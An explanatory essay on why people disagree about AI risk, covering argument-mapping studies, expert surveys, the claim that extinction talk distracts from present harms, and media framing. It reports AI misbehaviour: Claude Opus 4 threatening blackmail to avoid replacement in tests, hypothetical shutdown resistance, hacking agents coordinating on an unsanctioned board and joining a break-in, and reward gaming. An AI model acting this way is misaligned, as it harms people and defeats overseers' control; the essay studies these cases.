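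The students checked whether the models had extracted the arguments correctly, but the percentages in the table also depend on the later steps. For those steps, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed with one another. On existential risk, both DeepSeek and Claude found about 74% of the conflicts, and for those the labels matched about 85% of the time. Errors on that scale are unlikely to overturn a two-thirds majority for causes and forecasts, but they could easily double or halve a category as small as definitions.

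### LeCun and Yampolskiy

For example, the method compares LeCun and Yampolskiy, who appeared in separate episodes. LeCun concluded that people can manage the catastrophic risks of AI by developing it gradually, while Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence.

LeCun argues that engineers will first build a system about as smart as a cat, then smarter ones, adding guardrails as they go. He compares this to turbojets, which engineers made safe by refining the designs for decades, without starting from a general theory of safety. He expects many groups to be building AI at once, so if some systems go rogue, people can use the good ones against them. He also sees no reason why AI would try to dominate anyone, since the drive to dominate belongs to social species and people have little incentive to build it in.

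Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that refining a design works only if you survive the failures. A company can recover from a cyberattack, but an existential risk allows no second chance. He also doesn't think checking the system in advance would be enough. Mathematical verification can approach certainty but never reach it, and a system that rewrites itself could store parts of its code somewhere its makers haven't checked.

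The models found seven conflicts between these arguments and classed three as roots:

1. Will AI's abilities grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up? (a forecast)
2. Could good AI systems make a catastrophic failure recoverable? (causal)
3. Does the historical pattern, in which people find countermeasures to each new technology, apply to risks that allow no second chance? (factual)

The other four conflicts, including the one between the turbojet and the perpetual motion machine, depend on the first question, how quickly abilities are growing. This makes the disagreement clearer, because someone could investigate that question, whereas it is hard to know how to settle a clash between two analogies.

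The classification is debatable, though. The second and third questions both depend on Yampolskiy's claim that there is no second chance, so they may be one disagreement. Whether a historical pattern will hold for a new kind of risk also seems more a matter of forecasting than of fact.

Some of the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy may still be confusion about words. LeCun says that the risks are "manageable", while Yampolskiy says that nobody can *guarantee* safety *permanently*. Suppose AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping control each year. The chance of an escape would be about 1% over ten years, which LeCun could reasonably call manageable, but about 63% over a thousand years, which would support Yampolskiy's claim that permanent safety can't be guaranteed. Both would be right, and the dispute would be smaller than it looked, though they would still disagree about whether people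 could recover from an escape.

### What the count could miss

The method records a disagreement only when two people make incompatible claims about the same thing, so it is poorly suited to finding people who use one word for different things. Suppose one guest says that AGI will be easy to control, and another says that it will be impossible to control. The first means a better version of today's chatbots, the second means a system that can outwit all of humanity, and neither says so. If the models process the sentences literally, they will probably record a disagreement about the future. If they detect the two meanings, they should drop the pair, because one person could hold both views. Either way, the pair isn't counted as a disagreement about definitions.

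That category can capture open disagreements about how to use a word, such as the one between LeCun and Hassabis over "general". Even there the models often have to guess, because speakers left 39.7% of their definitions unstated. The models also worked from summaries rather than the guests' own words, and a summary can hide an odd use of a term.

The 4.0% is therefore a poor estimate of how much of the debate is about the meanings of words. But most of the disagreements about causes and forecasts probably weren't misunderstandings. The guests usually gave several reasons for each conclusion, and it's hard to give several reasons for thinking that AGI is dangerous without revealing roughly what kind of system you mean.

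Some disagreements don't fit the five types well. Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for existential risk are untestable and self-contradictory, since they require an AI clever enough to destroy the world but too stupid to understand its instructions. Yudkowsky, on another episode, described step by step how an AI might deceive its operators and escape. The models classed the question of whether such arguments are testable as factual, but it is at least partly about what should count as evidence. Koçak and colleagues say much the same in their discussion of the pair.

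The 9,182 pairs also come from only 193 conclusions, so a single conclusion can appear in about a hundred of them. Koçak and colleagues account for this in their statistics and still find causes and forecasts among the roots more often than expected from their share of the premises.

A bigger limitation is that the guests are not representative of the public. Most are experts or close to it, they have hours to explain themselves, and Fridman often asks them to clarify their terms. People who get twenty seconds on television or read only a headline are far more likely to be misunderstood or to misunderstand others. The study is good evidence that well-informed people really disagree about AI, but weak evidence about whether everyone else does.

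### Jobs and relationships

On the other two topics, most of the opposed pairs didn't contradict each other (about 63% on jobs and 74% on relationships). For example, an optimist might say that AI will create new kinds of work, and a pessimist that most of the profits will go to a few companies. Both could be right, though a producer would probably introduce them as opponents on a programme.

Two people talk past each other only if at least one of them is trying to answer the other, and most of these guests were never in conversation. The economist Paul Krugman said that today's automation is not a different kind of threat from earlier shifts, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that talk of controlling AGI distracts from immediate problems such as job losses. The two men were discussing different questions. The models at first marked their conclusions as contradictory, but then found no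 claim on which their arguments conflicted. Koçak and colleagues do lean towards the view that people are talking past each other about relationships, where they think the two sides differ over what they are claiming.

When the guests did conflict, they sometimes disagreed about values. Sam Altman and Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether everyone will share the gains and whether the job market will correct itself, which are causal questions. They also disagree about whether people hurt by a change that is good on average should get emergency help, which is a question of values that no forecast can settle.

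Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, says that 80% of its conversations make users feel better. Huberman doesn't dispute such figures. He objects that human company is better, and more accurate measurements of users' moods wouldn't answer that objection. Disagreements about definitions are also more common on this topic, at 10.4% of the roots, because people differ about what counts as a genuine relationship. These shares are very uncertain, however, because they are based on only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions.

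### Eight weeks of argument

A better way to test whether people misunderstand each other is to have them talk. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out exactly where and why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

Half of the 22 participants were sceptical about existential risk from AI, and half were concerned about it. The sceptics were two experts and nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events over a year or two. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded the project, recommended some of them.

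The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also did background reading and questioned outside experts, including some from Google DeepMind.

The organisers defined the catastrophe as AI causing, by 2100, either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This left little room for the usual confusion about p(doom). Yet at the start the median sceptic put the probability at 0.10% and the median concerned participant at 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%.

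Much of this small movement had nothing to do with the other side's arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously. A fourth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover", and may have been just as worried as before about what AI would do.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered whether the groups had misunderstood each other. In a final survey, they asked participants for the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of its opponents' case closely matched what the opponents had written. The concerned group knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and that too much of the case for AI risk was theoretical. The sceptics knew that the concerned group was impressed by the speed of progress and thought nobody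 knew how to give AI the right goals. Some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument without understanding it deeply. But misunderstanding seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. The best one for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Knowing the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

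Part of the reason is arithmetic. If you think something has a 0.1% chance of happening, you can't also think there's a good chance that you will soon find it likely. A 10% chance of raising your estimate to 1% accounts for the whole 0.1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. The median sceptic gave METR's finding only a 1% chance of happening, and would have raised the probability of catastrophe to 1% if it did. That would be a tenfold increase, but it would still leave the sceptic far below the concerned group.

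Other questions that people often argue about mattered very little. Faster US economic growth would not have changed either group's median forecast, and AI solving new mathematical problems would have had little effect. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether people they trusted would change their minds (superforecasters for the sceptics, respected safety researchers for the concerned). Participants may have been deferring to these people, although Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants expected their peers to change their minds only for a good reason.

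The remaining differences were more general. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems first. These are substantive disagreements that a definition wouldn't resolve and an experiment wouldn't resolve quickly.

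The groups were much closer on some other questions:

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100? | 90% | 88% |
| Will AI kill more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100? | 1% | 32% |
| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? | 0.12% | 20% |
| Will AI cause extinction, halve the population or make life miserable within 1,000 years? | 30% | 40% |
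| When will AI replace humans as the main force shaping the future? | 2450 | 2045 |

The last two rows complicate the case that the disagreement is about substance. The organisers exposed the disagreement by defining the question carefully. If they hadn't fixed an event and a date, a sceptic and a concerned participant could each have said there was about a one-in-three chance of AI turning out terribly, and gone home thinking they agreed.

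It isn't unusual for adversarial collaborations to end without either side winning over the other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% said beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. The small shift in beliefs about AI risk is therefore not a sign that this debate is especially hard to settle.

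The project was small, and the organisers chose participants because they disagreed. The sceptics had already put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in an earlier tournament that included arguments with experts. So the result shows that disagreement can persist after a great deal of patient explanation, but not how much of the disagreement in the ordinary debate would.

### Whether experts know the arguments

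A third possibility is that some people disagree because they have never come across the other side's arguments. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project had 25 to 100 hours to learn them, and most AI researchers have not done anything like that.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in AI. One question was about "instrumental convergence", the idea that staying switched on helps a system reach almost any goal, which is a central step in the argument for loss of control. Yet 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% said that they knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which understates their knowledge.) A third knew little or nothing of the "alignment problem", the problem of getting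 AI to pursue human values and interests.

Respondents who knew these ideas tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

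The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. The direction of causation is also unclear, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. Only about 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well, and they probably included most of the safety researchers in the sample, whom Field recruited largely through a fellowship on AI safety. About 90% of the people who received the survey by email didn't answer it.

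Researchers can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means. And 43% were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", a standard idea in machine learning that has nothing to do with catastrophe. Many researchers don't know the vocabulary of neighbouring fields because they specialise.

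The survey also found signs of the confusion about words that the podcast study may have missed. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least 19% agreed with both. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, such as a weapon designed with a weaker system. If so, counting them as either worried or unworried about "AI risk" would misrepresent them.

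Field tested whether reading about the subject changed people's minds. Respondents read one of four short passages, three about the dangers of advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the differences were too small to show that the warnings had any effect. A passage that takes five minutes to read may be too short. But the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project had 80 hours, and their median forecast rose by 0.02 percentage points, even though some of them named instrumental convergence as one of the other side's best arguments.

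## The case that talk of extinction hides present harms

Some critics think the argument over extinction forecasts does harm whichever side wins. While experts debate whether AI could kill everyone, armies are using it to choose targets and employers are using it to watch their workers. The critics make three independent claims: that warnings of extinction take attention from these present harms, that they advertise AI by making it look powerful, and that they let companies pose as the only ones who can be trusted with it.

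A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for serious discussion of "actual risks". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, argued in remarks that Belshaw reproduces in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* that AI already threatens low-paid workers, marginalised people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe. If we wait for a threat that also includes "the most privileged person in the entire world", she said, we imply that threats to everyone else don't matter until then. In the December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O’Sullivan makes all three of the critics' claims and says that the executives have cast themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians".

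More essays followed in September 2026, after Anthropic employees said publicly that AI might kill everyone. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms", though she doesn't try to guess what the executives believe. She also finds the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

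Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), describes a US military analyst who used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot made up the detail that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to CNN, military planes had already taken off to support a boarding operation when officials discovered the mistake. Marcetic accepts that a future superintelligence is worth worrying about, but he argues that AI is already dangerous because it is unreliable, and that exaggerating its abilities encourages people to trust it. But ordinary salesmanship could also have led the analyst to trust the chatbot too much. And a war between two nuclear powers is the kind of catastrophe that people on the other side of this argument worry about.

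The political left, where most of these essays appeared, was divided. On the day Lennard's essay came out, The Nation published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), which advised being afraid and regulating aggressively.

### The distraction argument in steps

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the first claim roughly as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate the discussion of policy while they argue for self-regulation. It leads companies to frame public debate around future risks. And it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
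2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from dealing with those harms.

The first premise is empirical. For each effect, a critic has to show that it is happening and that talk of extinction caused it. The second premise also contains an empirical assumption, though it looks like a point of logic. It assumes that time spent on future risks would otherwise go to present ones, but that time might otherwise go to another subject, such as tax policy.

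Swoboda and colleagues think the first premise is mostly unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it would have attracted investors and alarmed people at the same time. AI executives have a lot of influence over policy, but so do tobacco and energy executives, who usually play risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk.

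Their evidence about companies is weaker. They point out that Google's chief executive called biased pictures from its image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But a company can fix an embarrassing product and still prefer to talk to legislators about the distant future. (One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.) They also accept some trade-offs. Removing biased material from a model's training data might reduce discrimination without helping to prevent a loss of control, so a laboratory with only one spare team would have to choose between them.

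Even if talk of extinction does draw attention away from present harms, it doesn't follow that people should talk about extinction less. That also depends on how serious the risk is, just as whether a fire alarm is worth the disruption depends on whether there is a fire. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project could agree about how much attention the subject takes from present harms and still disagree about whether that is too much.

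### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument's conclusion, rather than its premises, on members of the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

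One group in each experiment read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about present dangers, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

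The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Change when first measured | Change in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
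| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If worry about extinction crowded out worry about present harms, these numbers should be negative. Five of the six are positive, though only the +0.18 is statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi correct for testing many hypotheses.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The third experiment, which was larger, found a small rise instead. The fall looks like distraction, and a second one would have seriously undermined the claim in the paper's title. A simple average of the two results is a small fall, about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale.

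Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that the present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both about equally, but this is hard to interpret because a scale that stops at 10 leaves little room to distinguish losing a job from human extinction.

Five headlines are little exposure, and the control group had already been exposed to a year of news about AI and extinction. Participants could also rate every harm highly, whereas a legislator with time for one hearing has to choose a subject. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more cautious than the title, saying only that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones.

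### Legislators, newspapers and funders

The experiments therefore leave open whether extinction crowds out other subjects in parliaments, newsrooms and funding bodies, where attention is scarcer. The evidence there consists mostly of examples, and people can read the same example in opposite ways. Swoboda and colleagues count President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI against the distraction argument, because it dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. O’Sullivan counts it in favour, because its strongest obligations fell on the developers of very large models. O’Sullivan's test is the better one, since an order can mention a harm without requiring anybody to do much about it. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

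At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit in Britain, three of the four round tables about risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. That may only be because international summits choose global problems. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it didn't rule out catastrophe.

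Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, draws on his experience of policy meetings. He writes that people who warn of existential risk have been much more persuasive to lawmakers and journalists than sceptics have, partly because decades of science fiction prepared the audience. This is one participant's impression, but he isn't trying to discredit the people he disagrees with, whom he describes as well-meaning experts.

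Warnings about extinction don't seem to have distracted voters much from data centres. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, by Political Wire (November 2026), reports that Americans sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local votes on 3 November, after two months of argument about extinction. Nobody knows how those votes would have gone without that argument.

There is less evidence about newspapers. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines that found alarming coverage of AI often had existential themes. That finding doesn't show what the newspapers would have printed instead.

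Groups that work on present harms continued to raise money after extinction became front-page news. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, $1.33 million over three years. Ford's 2021 grant to the group had been $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But these groups' grants can grow while their share of total funding shrinks, and O'Sullivan is worried about their share. He thinks young researchers are choosing to work on superintelligence instead of present harms because it offers more money and prestige. Counting grants and doctoral topics over several years would be a fair test of this.

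### Danger as an advertisement

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that companies can advertise a product by saying it might kill people, because anything able to destroy humanity must be extremely powerful and therefore worth a great deal of money. He uses the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that both feeds on hype and adds to it. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru makes a similar accusation in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She says that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk are selling "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" systems when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable" ones.

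In *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, a *New York Times* essay of June 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport compares the companies to a carmaker announcing that its trucks may burst into flames and that it can't do anything about it. He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop building the technology at once and lobby to make others stop. If they don't believe them, he says, they are frightening millions of people for money, perhaps to raise their share price before going public, to attract engineers who like this sort of talk, or to get rules that hold back smaller rivals.

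Comparing what people say in public and in private could help separate fear from marketing, since someone exaggerating for customers would presumably be calmer among colleagues. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic started the September argument, says that many executives and senior researchers instead choose milder words for the press than they use in private. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces his statement, which also says that "this is not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees are generally more worried. All three share the fear they are vouching for, so internal messages would be better evidence.

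Another test of a warning is whether it hurt the company's business. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, but declined to release it to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting software bugs. It released a version with safeguards in June. Newport suspects a publicity stunt, and asks why Anthropic couldn't have added the safeguards in April. The safeguards may have taken two months to build. Anthropic gave up two months of public sales and improved its reputation for caution, so the episode fits either explanation. The US government then put the new models on an export-control list, and Anthropic temporarily had to disable access. Anthropic didn't choose to lose that business, so the loss isn't evidence of sincerity, but it shows that advertising danger can be bad for business.

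The warnings are also older than the products. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and Seymour notes that OpenAI was founded in 2015 partly out of fear of AI, when it had nothing to sell. Share prices are weaker evidence that the warnings aren't advertising. Lennard mentions that AI stocks fell during the September warnings, but they could have fallen for other reasons.

Several of the critics think the fear is sincere. Seymour has no doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are speaking in good faith. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the industry has promoted the myth of its own genius so successfully that it has come to believe it. The remaining claim is about the effects of voicing that fear. Marcus states it most strongly, writing that whenever people scream that AI will kill us all, venture capitalists "toss in billions more".

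Fear of AI did help create the companies that are now building it. Yudkowsky helped DeepMind's founders find money, and OpenAI's founders wanted to compete with DeepMind after Google bought it. It is harder to say whether that fear also explains the much larger investments since 2023, because by then investors had seen ChatGPT succeed.

### The only safe hands

Seymour writes that people at these companies justify their work by the danger, because if conscientious people don't build AI, somebody worse will. He doesn't accept this reasoning. Coxon describes his former colleagues at Anthropic in almost the same way. In a passage quoted in NextDraft's *Between the Hammer and the Anvil*, he writes that they "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". The critics and at least one insider agree about how people at Anthropic reason, and the remaining question is whether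 that reasoning is sound.

Newport's dilemma has a way out, because a person can sincerely fear AI and also think that quitting would make things worse. If a careful company closes and its rivals carry on at the same speed, the world loses its most careful developer and gains nothing. But if the careful company's presence makes the others hurry, it would have done better never to start. Newport replies that someone else's willingness to do wrong doesn't entitle you to do it. He points out that when American biotechnology companies became worried about genetic engineering in the 1990s, they lobbied for limits instead of racing to clone a human being.

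The industry's history is a reason to distrust the "safe hands" argument. OpenAI's founders wanted a more responsible rival to DeepMind. Some OpenAI executives later left to found Anthropic, which presents itself as a more responsible rival to OpenAI. There are now three companies in the race, and the same argument could equally justify a fourth.

Gebru says the executives also use their warnings to lobby for self-regulation, so they can avoid liability under existing laws. David Sacks, an investor and AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of spreading fear for nearly the opposite reason, to bring in regulation that would burden its competitors. Both use the term "regulatory capture". A general statement in favour of regulation, like Amodei's, doesn't settle whether either is right. It would be more useful to know which bills a company supported, whether those bills were binding, and whether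 small developers could afford to comply.

### Newport's version

By September, Newport had largely decided that people at Anthropic and OpenAI mean what they say, and he sees this as the problem. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that neither company can build a superintelligence, but that trying to build one does real, avoidable damage.

Newport's example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport describes an agent as an ordinary program that asks a language model what to do next, does it, reports the result to the model and asks again. Millions of programmers use agents without much trouble. Newport says that OpenAI gave the agents in this test hacking tools, removed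 their restrictions and let them run for long periods without supervision, because it saw the test as a milestone on the way to superintelligence. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by METR (August 2026), supports his claim that the precautions were poor. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

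His claim that the companies can't build superintelligence is weaker. He says that nobody knows how to do it, that it would take many more key inventions, and that the hope of AI improving itself is an old science-fiction idea that lets people avoid technical detail. In November, METR published some of that detail in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). Public models now succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, which are the kind of work an AI would need to do to improve itself, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

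AI can also produce new ideas. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson describes a proof by OpenAI's AI of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of efficient computation. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

Newport is right that the abilities of language models are "jagged". *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on questions that are easy for people. The best five averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently, and most of the wrong answers came from problems with visual perception. But an AI that misreads pictures could still be very good at AI research. Now that AI is helping to make the missing inventions, it is hard to be as confident as Newport that they are far away, though none of this shows that superintelligence is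 close or that language models alone will get there.

His argument about the damage doesn't depend on superintelligence being a fantasy. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was trying to build it, and if it is possible, trying to build it is more dangerous than he thinks. He wants companies to stop racing to build more powerful agents of this kind and suggests that Congress should step in, and someone who gives extinction a 20% chance could support the same law.

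## How news reports and online videos frame AI danger

Most people with an opinion about the Hugging Face break-in haven't read METR's report on it. They saw a headline or a video, or talked to somebody who had, and everyone who passed the story on chose what to leave out. Suppose again that engineers tell a model to finish its task no matter what, then try to shut it down 100 times, and it blocks 7 of the attempts. On its way to the public, the finding might go through four versions:

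1. The engineers' paper gives the instruction and both numbers, and explains that all this happened in a laboratory.
2. A press officer writes that the model "sometimes blocked its own shutdown in tests". The instruction has gone, and so have the numbers.
3. An editor shortens this to "AI blocks its own shutdown", which sounds like an event rather than a test.
4. Someone posts that the AI "wanted to live" and "escaped" its makers' control. The model now has a wish that nobody measured.

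The story can become distorted along this chain without anyone lying, because everyone in it was short of space. The last version exaggerates the danger, but it can also make a real danger look silly. A reader who later learns that the AI said to have "wanted to live" was following a badly worded instruction may decide that the whole subject is nonsense. But many safety researchers worry precisely about systems that resist shutdown because of a badly worded instruction.

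### A drone that killed nobody

Some stories are already wrong before any newspaper reports them. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a conference on air combat at the Royal Aeronautical Society in London. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) quotes his story about a drone that had to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision. "We were training it in simulation," Hamilton said. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying sites, so it killed the operator when the operator said no. When the trainers took points away for killing the operator, the drone instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

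There had been no simulation. On 2 June the society added a note to its website in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". The story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) gave no further details of where it came from. An Air Force spokesperson suggested that people had taken Hamilton's comments out of context, but that is hard to reconcile with his statement that "We were training it in simulation".

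Vice ran the story on 1 June under a headline about a drone that "Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test". At 8.37 that evening its editors put quotation marks around "Kills" and stressed that no actual person had died. They changed the headline at 12.55 a.m. because the Air Force had denied running such a test, and again at 7.30 because of the society's note. Lead Stories' *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation* (2023) reproduces the final version, which ends with "in Simulated Test", so a hurried reader could still think the test had taken place.

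Vice asked Hamilton's unit for comment and published without an answer. The society that hosted the conference at first said that Hamilton was describing a "simulated test", so checking with it didn't help. Waiting until the next morning would have helped, but few editors want to miss the attention that such a story gets. According to Channel 4, the article drew tens of thousands of reactions on social media within hours. The BBC found several experts in defence and AI who were very sceptical of the story.

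The large news organisations mostly kept the word "simulation". Fox News, for example, wrote that a "US military AI drone simulation kills operator before being told it is bad". But they and others described the drone as if it had a mind. In The Guardian (2023), it "decided to 'kill'" its operator. The web address of PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* preserves an older headline in which the operator wouldn't let the drone kill everything it "wanted to". In an Instagram video that Tuquero (2023) rated false in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, a man said that the drone "had a mind of its own". Hamilton himself had used this kind of language first, saying that the system "started realising" that the operator was keeping it from getting points.

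PC Gamer wrote in its correction, "The robots aren't turning against us just yet." That is fair about the drone, but the fault Hamilton described is real. AI systems sometimes earn a high score in a way their makers never intended. In one well-known case, researchers asked a program to design the fastest creature in a simulated world, and it produced a very tall one that fell over. Hamilton still maintained that a drone attacking its operator was "a plausible outcome". Someone who remembers only that the Air Force denied the story could easily conclude that the fault was made up.

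### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Anthropic, by contrast, did run the tests in which its models attempted blackmail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a 120-page safety report on two new models, gives the first account, and Willison (2025) quotes the passage. The testers had one of the models, Claude Opus 4, act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing its values.

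The same document calls such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit" in the finished model. This is compatible with the 84%, which comes from a situation that the testers built to produce blackmail. Similarly, most drivers will brake hard if a child runs into the road, but they rarely need to. According to Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it*, the testers left the model a choice between threatening someone and accepting its replacement. When it had other options, it sometimes emailed pleas to the company's decision-makers instead. A reporter can accurately quote either the 84% or the word "rare", but readers need both to understand the result.

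Fortune (2025) told readers about the fictional company, the planted secret and the instruction. Ynetnews' headline, *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators*, wrongly presented the people who built the model as the victims. The target was a fictional engineer, and the article itself mentions the fictional company. The Decoder described a model that "sometimes started showing a mind of its own".

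The tests then entered a public database of AI incidents and hazards kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Software writes the database's summaries. OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025) says that models "issued blackmail threats against engineers" and calls this "unexpected autonomy". It mentions "research experiments", but its summary doesn't explain that the engineers were invented, or that the testers had arranged the emails to see whether the model would resort to blackmail.

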